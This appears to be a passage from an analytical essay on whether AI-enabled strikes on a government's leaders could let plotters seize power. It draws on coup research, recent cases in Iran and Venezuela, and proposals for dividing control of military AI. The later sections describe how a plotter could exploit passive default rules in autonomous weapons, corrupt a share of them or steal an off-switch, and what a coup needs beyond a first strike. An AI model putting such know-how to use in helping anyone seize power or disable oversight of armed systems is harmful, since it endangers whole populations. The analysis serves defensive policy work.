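Suppose premises 2 to 4 are true, and an attack leaves nobody able to organise resistance in time. Whether the attackers then control the state, as in premise 5, depends on whose orders thousands of surviving officers and officials decide to follow the next morning.

### Paralysis, a new head and control

An attack on a government's leaders can have three quite different results:

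- **Paralysis:** for a time nobody gives orders, or nobody receives them.
- **A new head:** somebody else takes the top office, and the army and the ministries go on serving it.
- **Control:** the attackers give the orders, and soldiers and officials carry them out.

The political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz distinguish three outcomes when an autocratic leader loses power. Someone from the same ruling group may replace him while the regime persists, elected leaders may take over, or a different group may set up a new autocracy. A general who already belongs to the ruling group can come close to controlling the state just by replacing the leader, while junior officers or a company head who did the same would still be far from controlling it.

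The strike on Khamenei suggests that even paralysis is hard to achieve. *Trump calls death of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei the ‘single greatest chance’* (Gambrell, Toropin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran was in a near-total internet blackout that day, and that its foreign minister could say only that Khamenei was alive "as far as I know". Iranian forces still retaliated, and about 12 hours after the attacks began, the American military reported hundreds of Iranian missile and drone attacks.

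The Revolutionary Guards had partly prepared for this. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) describes "Mosaic Defense", a plan the Guards adopted after the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. It decentralised their ground forces and spread them among towns and cities, ready for a guerrilla war. Because the plan covered ground troops facing an invasion, it can't fully explain the missile launches. But it shows that a state can train its forces to keep fighting when orders from the capital stop.

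### Assassinations that succeeded and assassinations that failed

The effect of killing a leader is hard to measure because assassination attempts are more common in countries that are already in trouble. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) addresses this by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Once an attacker has fired a shot or set off a bomb, luck has a lot to do with whether the leader dies. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Countries where the attempt failed are therefore a reasonable comparison for countries where it succeeded.

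"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" covers 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attackers used their weapon in 251 of these and killed the leader in 59. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt on an autocrat failed. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on institutions.

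This is good evidence that individual leaders matter, which supports the general idea behind decapitation strikes, but it is much weaker evidence for premise 5. Jones and Olken measured changes in institutions and wars, and did not test whether the killers gained anything. If killing a ruler usually handed the state to the killer, a shift towards democracy would be a surprising average result. Most of the attempts also targeted one person, whereas the attack in premise 4 removes much of a government at once.

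Part of the 13-point gap could also come from the effects of the failed attempts themselves. For instance, a surviving ruler may use the attempt to justify a crackdown.

The effect of removing a leader also seems to depend on whether the country has rules for replacing them. Zaryab Iqbal and Christopher Zorn studied assassinations of heads of state between 1952 and 1997 and found that the killings caused the most instability where succession was informal and unregulated.

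### Dictators who die in office

A leader's natural death also leaves the top office empty, but without an attacker. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz argue in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that most changes of leader create an opening for regime change but that death in office does not. Their summary of the evidence for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012.

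| Outcome | After a death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |

The regime collapsed within a year in only about ten of the 79 cases, and a new dictatorship followed in 70 percent of those.

One explanation for why regimes often survive a ruler's death is that the people he leaves behind chose to support him and owe their positions to the system, so they have a strong reason to agree quickly on a successor. When President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution gave the interim presidency to the chairman of the Senate, but the prime minister took it and the regime carried on. Among highly personal dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, 22 percent collapsed after the ruler's death, compared with 6 percent of dictatorships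 with such institutions.

The gap between the two columns overstates the effect of a death in office. The "other exits" include coups and revolts, which happen because a regime is already breaking down. Autocrats who die in office have also ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the rest, so they were probably more secure to begin with. Illness also gives the people around a ruler weeks or months to prepare, which a surprise attack would not.

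Still, the 6 percent figure shows that a vacancy in the leadership alone seldom leads to a coup, even in countries where soldiers have often considered one. The exceptions are cases where somebody was ready to take power. Within hours of the death of President Lansana Conté of Guinea in December 2008, after 24 years in power, Captain Moussa Dadis Camara announced on the radio that the army had dissolved the government. The prime minister at first insisted that he was still in charge, but he surrendered to the junta within days.

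These findings don't really contradict Jones and Olken's. A 13-point increase in the chance of a move to democracy is large, but most autocracies still survive the assassination of their leader.

### Armed groups that lose their leaders

Governments have tried decapitation most often against armed groups. Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* examines more than a thousand cases in which a state killed or captured the leaders of such groups. According to *No Silver Bullets*, Tankel's introduction to a set of reviews of the book, Jordan argues that some groups survive because they have a bureaucracy that can replace people, popular support that brings in recruits and money, and an ideology that doesn't depend on one person.

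According to Georgia Tech, Jordan's earlier research found that groups collapsed after losing a leader only 30 percent of the time, and less than 5 percent of the time if they were religious. Groups whose leaders survived were more likely to decline. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, Jordan applied her theory to al-Qaeda and expected that Osama bin Laden's death would not weaken it much.

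Governments may go after the leaders of the strongest groups, which would make decapitation look useless even if it helped. Patrick Johnston addressed this problem in 2012 with Jones and Olken's method and found that removing leaders did help governments defeat insurgencies. Craig Whiteside, who reviewed Jordan's work, agrees with her conclusion but disputes her numbers. Her source credits al-Qaeda in Iraq with five attacks in 2006, but he counted 1,104 public statements from the movement that year, nearly all of them claiming attacks.

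This research helps to answer how far losing a leader would paralyse a state during a coup and how easily the state could replace that leader. A state has far more bureaucracy than any armed group, and usually a written order of succession, so it should find a lost leader easier to replace. But it may be less used to such losses, because a peacetime cabinet, unlike an underground movement, does not expect them. The research provides almost no evidence on whether the attackers would gain control, because an American drone crew that kills a militant commander is not trying to take over his organisation.

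Whiteside gives the example of the Islamic State. After American forces killed its leader in 2019, the group announced a successor under a false name and did not reveal who he was. None of its distant branches renounced their allegiance. Their loyalty was to the position, which any suitable person could fill.

### Iran from March to December 2026

Iran has since gone through something similar on the scale of a state. Bocconi University's *Decapitation Without Collapse* notes that the authorities quickly formed an interim leadership council. Khamenei was 86, and the regime had been preparing for a transition since the war of June 2025. It also had many centres of power, including the Guards, the intelligence services and several councils of clerics and officials. The defence intelligence company Janes judged at the time of the strikes that such arrangements would let the regime keep making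 decisions. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the supreme leader, picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

A month into the war, senior Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the regime was battered but resilient and stable. More militant subordinates had often replaced the officials Israel killed, and no street protests had followed. President Trump claimed that regime change had already happened because the new leaders were "all very different", a standard that would count any replacement of a dead leader as regime change.

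Power did, however, move to people inside the state. According to the Institute for the Study of War, four men with long careers in the Guards reportedly pressed members of the Assembly to choose Mojtaba, and in some cases threatened them and their families. One of the four, Ahmad Vahidi, took command of the Guards in March, and Mojtaba formally confirmed him in August. Another, Hossein Taeb, now runs the Basij, the militia the regime uses against protesters. Vatanka (2026) argued in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime* as early as 18 March that the Guards' growing power mattered more than the succession.

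If these reports are right, a foreign strike helped an organised domestic faction strengthen its hold on the state. This is probably the best recent evidence for a weaker version of premise 5, in which removing leaders helps whoever is already in a position to replace them. But the faction was powerful before the strike, and it worked through the body that had the legal right to choose the successor.

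Mojtaba has not appeared in public. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported in July that he had missed the main funeral ceremonies for his father and had not sent even a written message. By then, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had been making the decisions. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* notes that in November President Masoud Pezeshkian said Mojtaba had told officials to end the state of "neither war nor peace" with the United States. Yet ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* reports that Pezeshkian has also described difficulty communicating with him, and that some commentators doubt he is alive.

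In early December, Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months* reported that an influential body of clerics in Qom had declared Mojtaba a marja, a senior religious authority whom believers may follow. Nobody had released a new photograph or recording of him since the war began. The country was under an American naval blockade, and its economy was suffering badly.

Nine months is too short to call the regime safe. But the case shows that officials will keep obeying written messages from a leader nobody sees, provided the messages come through people they already answer to. Whoever controls access to a hidden leader may therefore be able to take power without a public seizure, by governing in his name. People at the centre of a state could do this, but it would be hard for anyone else.

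### Venezuela after Maduro

The American raid in Venezuela removed Maduro but left his government in place. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez became acting president two days later. Trump passed over the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, saying that she lacked support and respect inside the country. Hurel, writing for RUSI, called Rodríguez a regime loyalist whom Trump had accepted "for now" as the person to deal with. Even after humiliating the Venezuelan armed forces, the United States chose to work through the officials who commanded them.

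Washington gained influence in Venezuela. On 6 January Trump announced that the country would hand over up to 50 million barrels of oil, although the state oil company said talks were still going on. He also refused to rule out sending troops. In *Striking the Top Without Invading*, Alrababah and Di Lonardo see the Venezuelan raid and the strike on Iran as parts of a new American approach of attacking a hostile state's leaders without invading. They think the aim was much less clear in Iran than in Venezuela.

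Influence of this kind suggests an argument for premise 5 that doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty. Attackers who can reach any official at any time could tell each new officeholder to obey or be the next target. Venezuela gives this some support, because Rodríguez had good reason to think the Americans could come back. Iran counts against it, since Israel killed more than 250 officials in a month and their successors did not give in. Plotters at home would find such a threat harder to keep up than a foreign air force does, because they would have to identify themselves to give instructions, and the officials they threatened would command soldiers nearby.

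### What the foreign attackers lacked

Defenders of the strong claim can fairly reply that coup plotters, unlike the attackers in 2026, have an organisation inside the state that is ready to take over.

On 28 February, Trump told Iranians to "take over your government" once the bombing was finished, and he offered the Guards immunity if they laid down their arms and "certain death" if they didn't. But a colonel tempted by the offer had nobody in Iran to surrender to and no rival headquarters to report to. Of the options in the officer's choice worked out earlier, he could resist or wait, but he had no coup to join. Civilians also had reason to be afraid. Gambrell and colleagues report that a human rights group had confirmed more than 7,000 deaths in the crackdown on protests shortly before the war.

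Michael Doran, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 weakened Slobodan Milošević's regime enough to trigger its collapse from within. He thinks the case is a poor guide to Iran, because Milošević was isolated and couldn't hit back beyond his borders. The way Milošević fell also supports the view that force alone doesn't transfer power. He fell 16 months after the bombing ended, when he refused to accept that he had lost an election, and a united opposition with a candidate and a network of activists was there to replace him.

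A foreign attack may also make a regime look stronger than it would be against plotters at home. Rivals who might have quarrelled over the succession share an enemy, and a general who switches sides looks like a traitor to the country as well as to the government. So we can't conclude from Iran and Venezuela that a domestic strike would fail.

Being an insider isn't enough to take power by killing a leader, either. On 26 October 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a private dinner. Kim ran one of the most feared organisations in the country, and he had arranged for the army's chief of staff to be in a building nearby. He left with the chief of staff, hid that he was the killer, and went with him to army headquarters instead of his own. Soldiers arrested Kim within hours, after Park's chief aide told them who had fired. The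 prime minister became acting president.

Seven weeks later Major General Chun Doo-hwan, who was leading the investigation into the murder, used a network of loyal officers to arrest the chief of staff and take over the army. He was president by the following September. Kim gained nothing by killing the head of state, while Chun took control of the country with the acting president still in office.

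### If the leaders vanished and nobody claimed power

A thought experiment can isolate a strike on leaders from everything that usually comes with it. One night a country's president, prime minister, defence minister and army chief all disappear. The networks are down until morning. Nobody claims responsibility or announces a new government.

A strike on a country's leaders would cause some hours of confusion, and probably rumours of war. Then most people would go to work. Garrison commanders would keep their troops in barracks and call one another, because standing instructions tend to require it and nobody would have ordered anything else. Deputies would run the ministries. Officials would check the order of succession, and the most senior survivor on it would call a meeting.

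Poland went through a milder version of this on 10 April 2010, when a plane crash near Smolensk killed 96 people, including President Lech Kaczyński, the chief of the general staff, the commanders of the army, navy and air force, and the head of the central bank. The speaker of the lower house took over the president's duties that day, as the constitution required, and voters elected a new president that summer. The prime minister and his cabinet were not on the plane, so the government remained in place. But the country had lost nearly all its top commanders at once, and nobody tried to exploit the loss.

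A state with weaker rules might do much worse. Several people could claim the succession, or regional commanders could stop taking orders from a capital they no longer recognised. The state would end up with a new head or break down. The attack alone could not give anyone control of the country, because nobody would have given an order that others could obey.

### If the army chief made the same strike

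Now suppose the army chief is behind the attack. Ten minutes later he orders every unit to stay in its barracks, and a brigade he trusts surrounds the ministries and the broadcaster. He announces that he has taken charge.

His chances look far better because the order comes from the person who normally gives it, and nearly everyone can obey it by doing nothing. A colonel can obey without supporting the coup or even knowing about it, and the people who could have told him to disobey are dead. If nobody knows who sent the drones, many officers might follow the army chief as the senior survivor of an attack, at least until someone finds out the truth, as Park's ministers did.

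But the army chief would also have had good chances without the strike, since elite officers succeeded in 76 percent of their coups in Albrecht and colleagues' data without any AI. In many of those coups the plotters detained the leader by ordinary means, so the figure doesn't measure how much removing a leader adds. It does suggest that the strike could raise an average elite officer's chances by at most about 24 percentage points, and probably less, since some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to who is alive.

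The strike might matter more for plotters of lower rank. A colonel who attempts a coup normally fails because someone with higher standing tells the troops to ignore him. If an attack killed the whole high command, he might be competing only with other colonels. A similar situation helped Captain Camara in Guinea, where the ruler had died and the rest of the government was weak. But the other colonels would be as senior as the plotter, and any of them could refuse to follow him, so he would still need to have won over several beforehand. The head of a business would have no military rank, so a garrison would ignore his order to stay in barracks.

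These cases are a small and hand-picked set, but they show how loosely the fate of the leader is tied to who ends up governing:

| Case | What happened to the leader | Who was ready to give orders | Who governed a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, October 1979 | Assassin killed him | The assassin, without troops | The prime minister |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Plotters held him | The junta and the high command | Gorbachev, with Yeltsin the stronger |
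| Guinea, 2008 | Died of illness | Junior officers | The junior officers |
| Niger, 2023 | Guards held him | The guard commander | The guard commander |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Americans flew him out | Nobody on the attackers' side | The vice president |
| Iran, 2026 | Israel killed him | Nobody on the attackers' side | His son, with the Guards |

### What a first strike has to be joined to

For a first strike to become a seizure, the plotters need several other things in place when it lands:

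- **Someone whose orders count.** This person needs standing with the armed forces before the strike, because there is no time to acquire it afterwards. Kim Jae-gyu ran an intelligence agency and had no authority over the army.
- **A way to reach the units.** A strike that also cuts every network can leave the claimant as silent as the government.
- **Some forces that will act.** They can be few, since most units only have to stay where they are, but they must hold the capital and protect the claimant.
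- **No better claimant at large.** A surviving deputy, a court or a parliament that can still meet gives undecided officers somebody else to obey.

Killing or detaining leaders helps directly only with the last of these, and even then it doesn't disable institutions that can replace their members. In Iran, the Assembly of Experts chose a new leader after its building was bombed. Hacking can also help with this last one by keeping rival claimants quiet.

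So premise 5 is false as it stands. A version of it is plausible for people who already command part of the state, but those people needed AI least in the past. Everyone else has to recruit support inside the state in advance, and each officer they approach may report them, as one did in Turkey. Fully automated forces could remove the need for willing troops, and perhaps for credibility with the army too, but no plotter has them in 2026.

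## How defenders can respond after a first strike

Suppose the plotters have a leader whom soldiers recognise, some troops and a way to reach the rest of the army, and they attack with drones and hackers at three in the morning. Premise 4 of the opposing claim is that this attack leaves the defenders no time to respond. Whether it does depends on how much time the defenders need compared with the plotters. Governments can prepare years in advance to reduce the time defenders need, though most ways of doing so have a drawback that plotters can exploit.

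### A time budget for the defenders

Defenders have to detect that something is wrong, confirm that it is a seizure and not an accident, reach the people who could help, decide with them what to do, and move forces or officials to the places that matter. The minutes in this table are invented. The last two columns assume that reaching other people takes four hours because of an attack on networks.

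| Step | Networks up, no plan | Networks up, orders agreed in advance | Networks cut, no plan | Networks cut, orders agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Confirm | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reach others | 40 | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| Decide | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Move | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total minutes | 150 | 90 | 350 | 90 |

Without a plan, the defenders need 150 minutes even if every phone works. If each commander already has orders for this situation, they need only 90, because nobody has to contact anyone or discuss what to do. Advance orders save an hour when networks work and more than four hours when they fail, as in premise 4.

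But advance orders also make it much more important to confirm correctly. A commander who is about to act alone because he is cut off from his superiors should be surer than one they can still call back. If the blackout adds an hour to confirmation, the total time rises from 90 minutes back to 150.

### When the plotters' clock stops

The strike might last five minutes, but afterward the plotters still need the uncommitted forces to take their orders. In Niger in 2023, the president's guards held him from the start, but the army command took about a day to accept the coup.

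Premise 4, then, holds only if the defenders need longer to respond than the plotters need to win the army's obedience. If a junta of colonels needs ten hours for that, an attack that raises the defenders' time from 150 minutes to 350 still leaves the defenders more than four hours to spare. An army chief whom most units obey by habit might need only two hours, and would then beat defenders who need 150 minutes but not those who need 90. Advance orders could therefore determine whether defenders can stop senior insiders, who are also the plotters most likely to know what the orders are.

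The 1981 coup attempt in Spain came close to a real test of how defenders can respond after a first strike. On the evening of 23 February, some 200 civil guards under Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero stormed the lower house of parliament during a vote on a new prime minister and took the cabinet and about 350 deputies hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. Senior ministry officials formed a provisional government in place of the captive ministers, led by Francisco Laína, the head of state security. King Juan Carlos, who was commander-in-chief, telephoned the regional commanders through the evening. At about a quarter past one in the morning, he appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the military to defend the constitution. Tejero surrendered around midday.

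Nearly seven hours passed between the storming of parliament and the king's broadcast, and most regional commanders didn't join the coup in that time. Defenders therefore had most of a night to respond, even after a strike on the whole cabinet. But the king was free and his phone worked. If the attackers had also reached the palace and cut its lines, the commanders would have been left with Laína's officials, whom few of them had reason to obey.

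### Successors and places to meet

With a line of succession, officers know in advance whose orders count. The United States has 18 office-holders in its line, and one of them stays away from the president's annual address to Congress, so the armed forces would still have a lawful commander if a strike killed everyone in the chamber.

A successor can't take over until people know that the leader is dead or unable to govern, and attackers may leave that in doubt for hours. Officials can also get the order of succession wrong. After a gunman wounded President Ronald Reagan in March 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House until the vice president returned. He also placed himself directly after the vice president, although the law puts two congressional leaders ahead of him. This did little harm because nobody was trying to seize power.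 During a coup, even a little confusion about succession would let each garrison choose whichever successor suited it.

Dispersing officials makes them harder to kill at once, but a fallback site protects them only if attackers don't know about it. Israeli hackers had found Iran's records of such sites, so a leader who followed the emergency plan might have gone to one the Israelis already knew about. Hiding also makes it harder to govern. A month into the war, Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Mojtaba Khamenei made decisions only "from time to time" and seemed largely isolated for his own protection.

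The Assembly of Experts, which elected him, coped better by meeting online instead of in the building that Israel bombed. It had a fixed membership and a recognised power to choose the leader, so it could work from anywhere. South Korean lawmakers in 2024 had to get past police and soldiers because they needed to vote in the chamber.

To meet online after a first strike, a parliament needs a connection that the attackers can't cut and a way to verify who is on the call. In 2024, fraudsters persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of his colleagues. Plotters could use the same trick to add fake members to an emergency session, or claim afterwards that the real members were fakes. Members could guard against this with physical security keys issued in peacetime, but they would need to have the keys with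 them when an attack came, possibly at night.

### Orders that need no contact with the top

Each new British prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander can act on the letter without contacting London, but he has to be certain that the government has been destroyed.

A government could prepare milder orders in case of a coup. One might forbid any unit from entering the capital without a code that no single general can issue. Another might require particular units to guard parliament, the courts and the broadcaster if those units lose contact with the ministry for an hour.

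An order to stay out of the capital is easier to obey but achieves less. It makes any unit on the move look suspicious, but it also keeps loyal forces away, which leaves the capital to whoever is already there, such as a disloyal palace guard. An order to move in lets loyal forces reach the capital, but it also gives rebel troops a cover story, because those on their way to the broadcaster can say they are protecting it. In Turkey in 2016, some of the soldiers the plotters sent out said their officers had told them it was an exercise.

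Defenders also have to decide how much of the plan to keep secret. Plotters who know the plan can station troops on the roads it uses, but a plan known only to its recipients does little to change what officers expect of each other. In the earlier worked example, an officer resists a coup if he thinks its chance of success is below 50 percent. If he knows that every other garrison also has orders to resist, he has good reason to think the chance is low, even with no news from the capital. The best compromise is probably to publish that the orders exist and what duty they impose, but keep the routes and units secret.

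### Several ways to communicate

Backup communications help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an attack has an independent 80 percent chance of cutting each route. With three routes, the chance of losing all of them is about 51 percent, and with five it is about 33 percent. If all five run through one exchange, the chance of losing them all is 80 percent again. Iran's central hubs had a similar weakness, since they gave Israel one place from which to listen.

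Old and simple equipment can help defenders. When four retired generals seized Algiers in April 1961 to stop France from giving up Algeria, President Charles de Gaulle went on television and radio and ordered soldiers not to obey them. Many French conscripts in Algeria heard him on battery-powered transistor radios, and their officers couldn't easily stop them from listening. Many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

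De Gaulle's speech worked because soldiers believed the voice was his. AI can now imitate voices well enough to make such trust harder, and the doubt may hurt a real leader as much as it helps a forger. At New Year 2019, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, who had been abroad recovering from a stroke, looked stiff in a video address. Some opponents called it a deepfake, though nobody showed that it was. A week later, soldiers briefly seized the national radio station and cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could still govern. A government could reduce the danger by giving each command a sealed code word that changes every month. This works for the army but doesn't help the public, whose presence in the streets mattered in Ankara and Seoul.

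### Armed forces outside the army

Many rulers also keep armed forces that don't answer to the army, such as presidential guards, militarised police and militias, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. In the main study, *Preventing Coups d'état*, Erica De Bruin (2018) combined new data on such forces with 16 case studies of coup attempts. She found that counterbalancing makes attempts less likely to succeed, mostly because members of a separate force have a reason to fight back: they can expect a junta of army officers to disband or demote them. The same forces did much less to stop plotters from coordinating.

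This matters for premise 4 because a force with its own reason to resist needs less persuading. Its commander knows what a coup would mean for him without a call from the president, so the force may save much of the time budgeted for reaching commanders and deciding what to do.

De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, uses data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. According to a review in The Strategy Bridge, it also finds that the risk of a coup attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new counterweight. The link holds for new militias and intelligence services but is not significant for presidential guards or militarised police. The direction of cause is uncertain, and De Bruin concedes that rulers may create such forces because they already fear a coup. Jerg Gutmann, reviewing the book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, asked how her results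 would change with other measures of counterbalancing. His own research had left him unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

Coup attempts against a counterbalanced regime are also more likely to grow into civil war, so this defence keeps the outcome undecided partly by increasing the violence. The review gives the example of the Dominican Republic, where a 1963 coup was bloodless and a 1965 coup led to a war.

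The presidential guard is the most relevant force in a strike on leaders. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and recorded whether the plotters captured the leader. Holding other factors constant, he estimates that plotters succeed about 84 percent of the time if they capture the leader and 25 percent if they don't. He puts their chance of capturing the leader at 56 percent when there is no separate guard and 28 percent when there is one. If both relationships were entirely causal, a guard would lower a coup's chance of success from about 58 percent to 42 percent. The true effect may well be smaller, since plotters with wide support in the army find it easier both to capture the leader and to win.

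Two of Matthews' cases show how a guard can give a leader time to get help. In November 1960, rebel troops surrounded the palace of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. His guard kept them out while his aides called for help, until two loyal divisions reached Saigon and the rebels surrendered. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the president of Bangladesh, had no such guard. When soldiers attacked his house in August 1975, his militia of about 30,000 was surrounded in its barracks. He tried to phone for help but was killed before any came.

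The history is a weaker guide to an attack by drones. Diem's guards only had to hold a wall against infantry, but a missile or a swarm of drones could kill the leader without getting past them. Guards can also be the plotters, as in Niger in 2023. Matthews excluded attempts that involved the guard from his estimate of its protective effect, so his figures don't cover such cases.

De Bruin's results are also limited in scope. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) says the book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, and doesn't cover self-coups. A president planning a self-coup would usually want a guard that answers only to him.

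### Dividing control of military AI

If armies come to depend on autonomous weapons, governments will also have to decide whose orders the machines obey. Forethought recommends that no single person control enough of them to stage a coup, and describes two ways to arrange this. Small groups of machines could answer to different officers, as platoons do now, so a general could use many of them only through human subordinates. Or large groups could act together, but only on orders that several people have approved, and a court could perhaps veto unlawful ones.

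A strike on leaders is a serious problem for the approval rule because it may kill the people who have to approve the defence. In the hypothetical plot of the earlier section, each target had a 19 percent chance of escaping. If the machines need approval from three members of a panel of five, the chance that at least three survive is about 5 percent. With a panel of 15 and the same three approvals, it is about 56 percent, but plotters would then have 15 people from whom to recruit three accomplices. A government could require fewer approvals for defensive orders, such as guarding a building, than for an attack, though soldiers often disagree about which orders are defensive.

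Forethought also wants several suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalties or software flaws can't affect a whole army. The suppliers should not all use the same company's AI to design their systems, because that company could then compromise them all. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that each robot could run systems from two companies, with one in control and the other able to shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems to use the robot. Forethought also proposes an off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as its makers intended.

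An off-switch, or a system with the power to shut robots down, is a sensible protection against robots that attack. It works less well against a plotter who only needs most robots to do nothing, because anyone who steals the switch or corrupts the system can disable the government's forces without commanding any of them.

### What the machines do when nobody gives orders

Davidson's point that a plotter might need only 10 percent of an army's AI systems depends on the other 90 percent doing nothing. Human coups also rely on most of the army waiting, but the plotter risks that any colonel might decide to resist. AI systems built to stay passive would remove that risk.

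Suppose an army has 1,000 combat robots, and 100 secretly obey the plotter. If the other 900 stay passive, the plotter's 100 face no opposition. If just one in nine of them resisted, the two sides would be equal in number. So the default rule for how the other robots respond can matter much more than the exact share of disloyal ones, and governments will have to choose that rule before they know what the crisis will look like.

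| Default rule | How a plotter could use it | What happens after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay passive | Corrupt a small share and rely on the rest to do nothing | Little, unless a foreign enemy attacks at the same time |
| Obey the last lawful order | Arrange a lawful-looking order beforehand, such as moving units away for an exercise | Units carry on with what may be an outdated task |
| Resist the seizure | Persuade the machines that the government is the one seizing power | Machines may fight loyal soldiers |

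The compromise of having robots obey the last lawful order would help a plotter who already has authority. An army chief could lawfully order most robots to a distant training area and strike the next day. The rule would work better against outsiders, who can't give lawful orders.

A rule of resistance would be the strongest deterrent if AI systems could tell who was in the right. Forethought concedes that it isn't clear how they should interpret the law when different parties make contradictory claims, as usually happens in a self-coup. Yoon, for example, said he was defending the constitution. Davidson suggests that the AI should act as it predicts the supreme court would rule if the judges were acting reasonably and in good faith. AI systems could still apply this standard if the actual judges were killed or captured, but they would have to decide a constitutional dispute in the middle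 of a battle, perhaps using information supplied by the plotters.

Forethought also tentatively raises the possibility of banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could still act against foreign invaders or against other AI systems on home soil, while human soldiers would deal with a human uprising. They could then block a plotter's robots without deciding whom to kill, though a plotter might respond by mixing human soldiers with the robots. Forethought expects both this ban and a rule requiring the weapons to follow the law to have dangerous edge cases, and wants many independent groups to search for them before anyone deploys the weapons.

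Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that a state can be too stable. The United States exists because part of the British empire broke the law to leave it, and robots that always upheld existing law would presumably have prevented that. Davidson agreed this was a real problem and said there was no neutral option. Today nobody has to decide in advance whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis, but once machines make up the army, their designers will have made that decision, whether or not they meant to.

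### Giving defenders the strongest cyber models first

Defenders can also try to make the network attack fail. Forethought recommends giving AI systems with powerful hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, above all the military and the AI companies, and only later to others.

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a trial of this idea. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos, which they use to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Governments rely heavily on software from companies like Apple and Google, so the repairs should help them too. The project also creates working relationships between an AI company and the operators of important networks, which would be hard to set up during a coup.

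The main weakness of giving defenders a head start is that it may be too short. Anthropic itself expected that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months. AISI has found that open-weight models trail the best models by less than a year. Defenders can repair the most important systems in that time only if somebody has already decided which they are, and a technology company may never make an army's old radio network a top priority.

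Anthropic also chose the partners without any agreed public rule. This is a minor problem if the plotter is an outsider with a stolen or copied model. It matters much more if the plotter runs an AI company or a government that can command one, since a head start for defenders doesn't threaten such a person. Forethought also warns that someone who uses AI to search a ministry's network for flaws can keep a few of them for later use, so it wants several parties to monitor defensive work closely.

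AI could save defenders more time by helping them detect and confirm an attack. A model that monitors a command network around the clock might distinguish a broken cable from a deliberate attack in seconds, while an engineer could need an hour. The cyber evaluations so far have measured almost none of this ability, because their simulated networks had no active defenders. Until someone tests it, the claim that AI will favour defenders during an actual strike is about as speculative as the claim that it will favour attackers.

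### False alarms and false pretexts

Faster responses leave less time to notice a mistake. Coups are so rare in stable countries that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checks once a day for signs of a coup, never misses one, and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In a country with one coup attempt per century, it would produce about 37 false alarms for each real one, so less than 3 percent of its alarms would be real. In a country with an attempt every five years, about 35 percent would be real.

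Requiring a second signal helps a great deal if the two are independent. If each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days, and an alarm in the stable country is then about 96 percent likely to be real. But a large power cut could easily trigger both at once by silencing the ministry's phones and its radio masts. Requiring both signals also helps attackers, who need to suppress only one to prevent an alarm.

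In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a very similar problem. It feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, leaders had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and tested whether the links to the general staff still worked. If the evidence pointed to a strike, the decision to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The designers had considered a fully automatic version but did not build it.

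Giving a person the final decision doesn't always prevent errors. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software classified the plane as an incoming missile. The soldiers could have held fire but accepted the classification. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, argued in 2016 that autonomy adds another risk, because every copy of a system may share the same flaw and fail at the same time. The damage then depends on how long people take to regain control.

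Automated systems can also trigger each other. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single wargame about a war between states in Asia is weak evidence about coups, but a counterbalanced country could easily face the same problem at home. If the army and the presidential guard each had robots with orders to resist a seizure of power, a fault that sent one side's robots out of their barracks might bring out the other's, and each side would then see the other's movements as confirming its fears.

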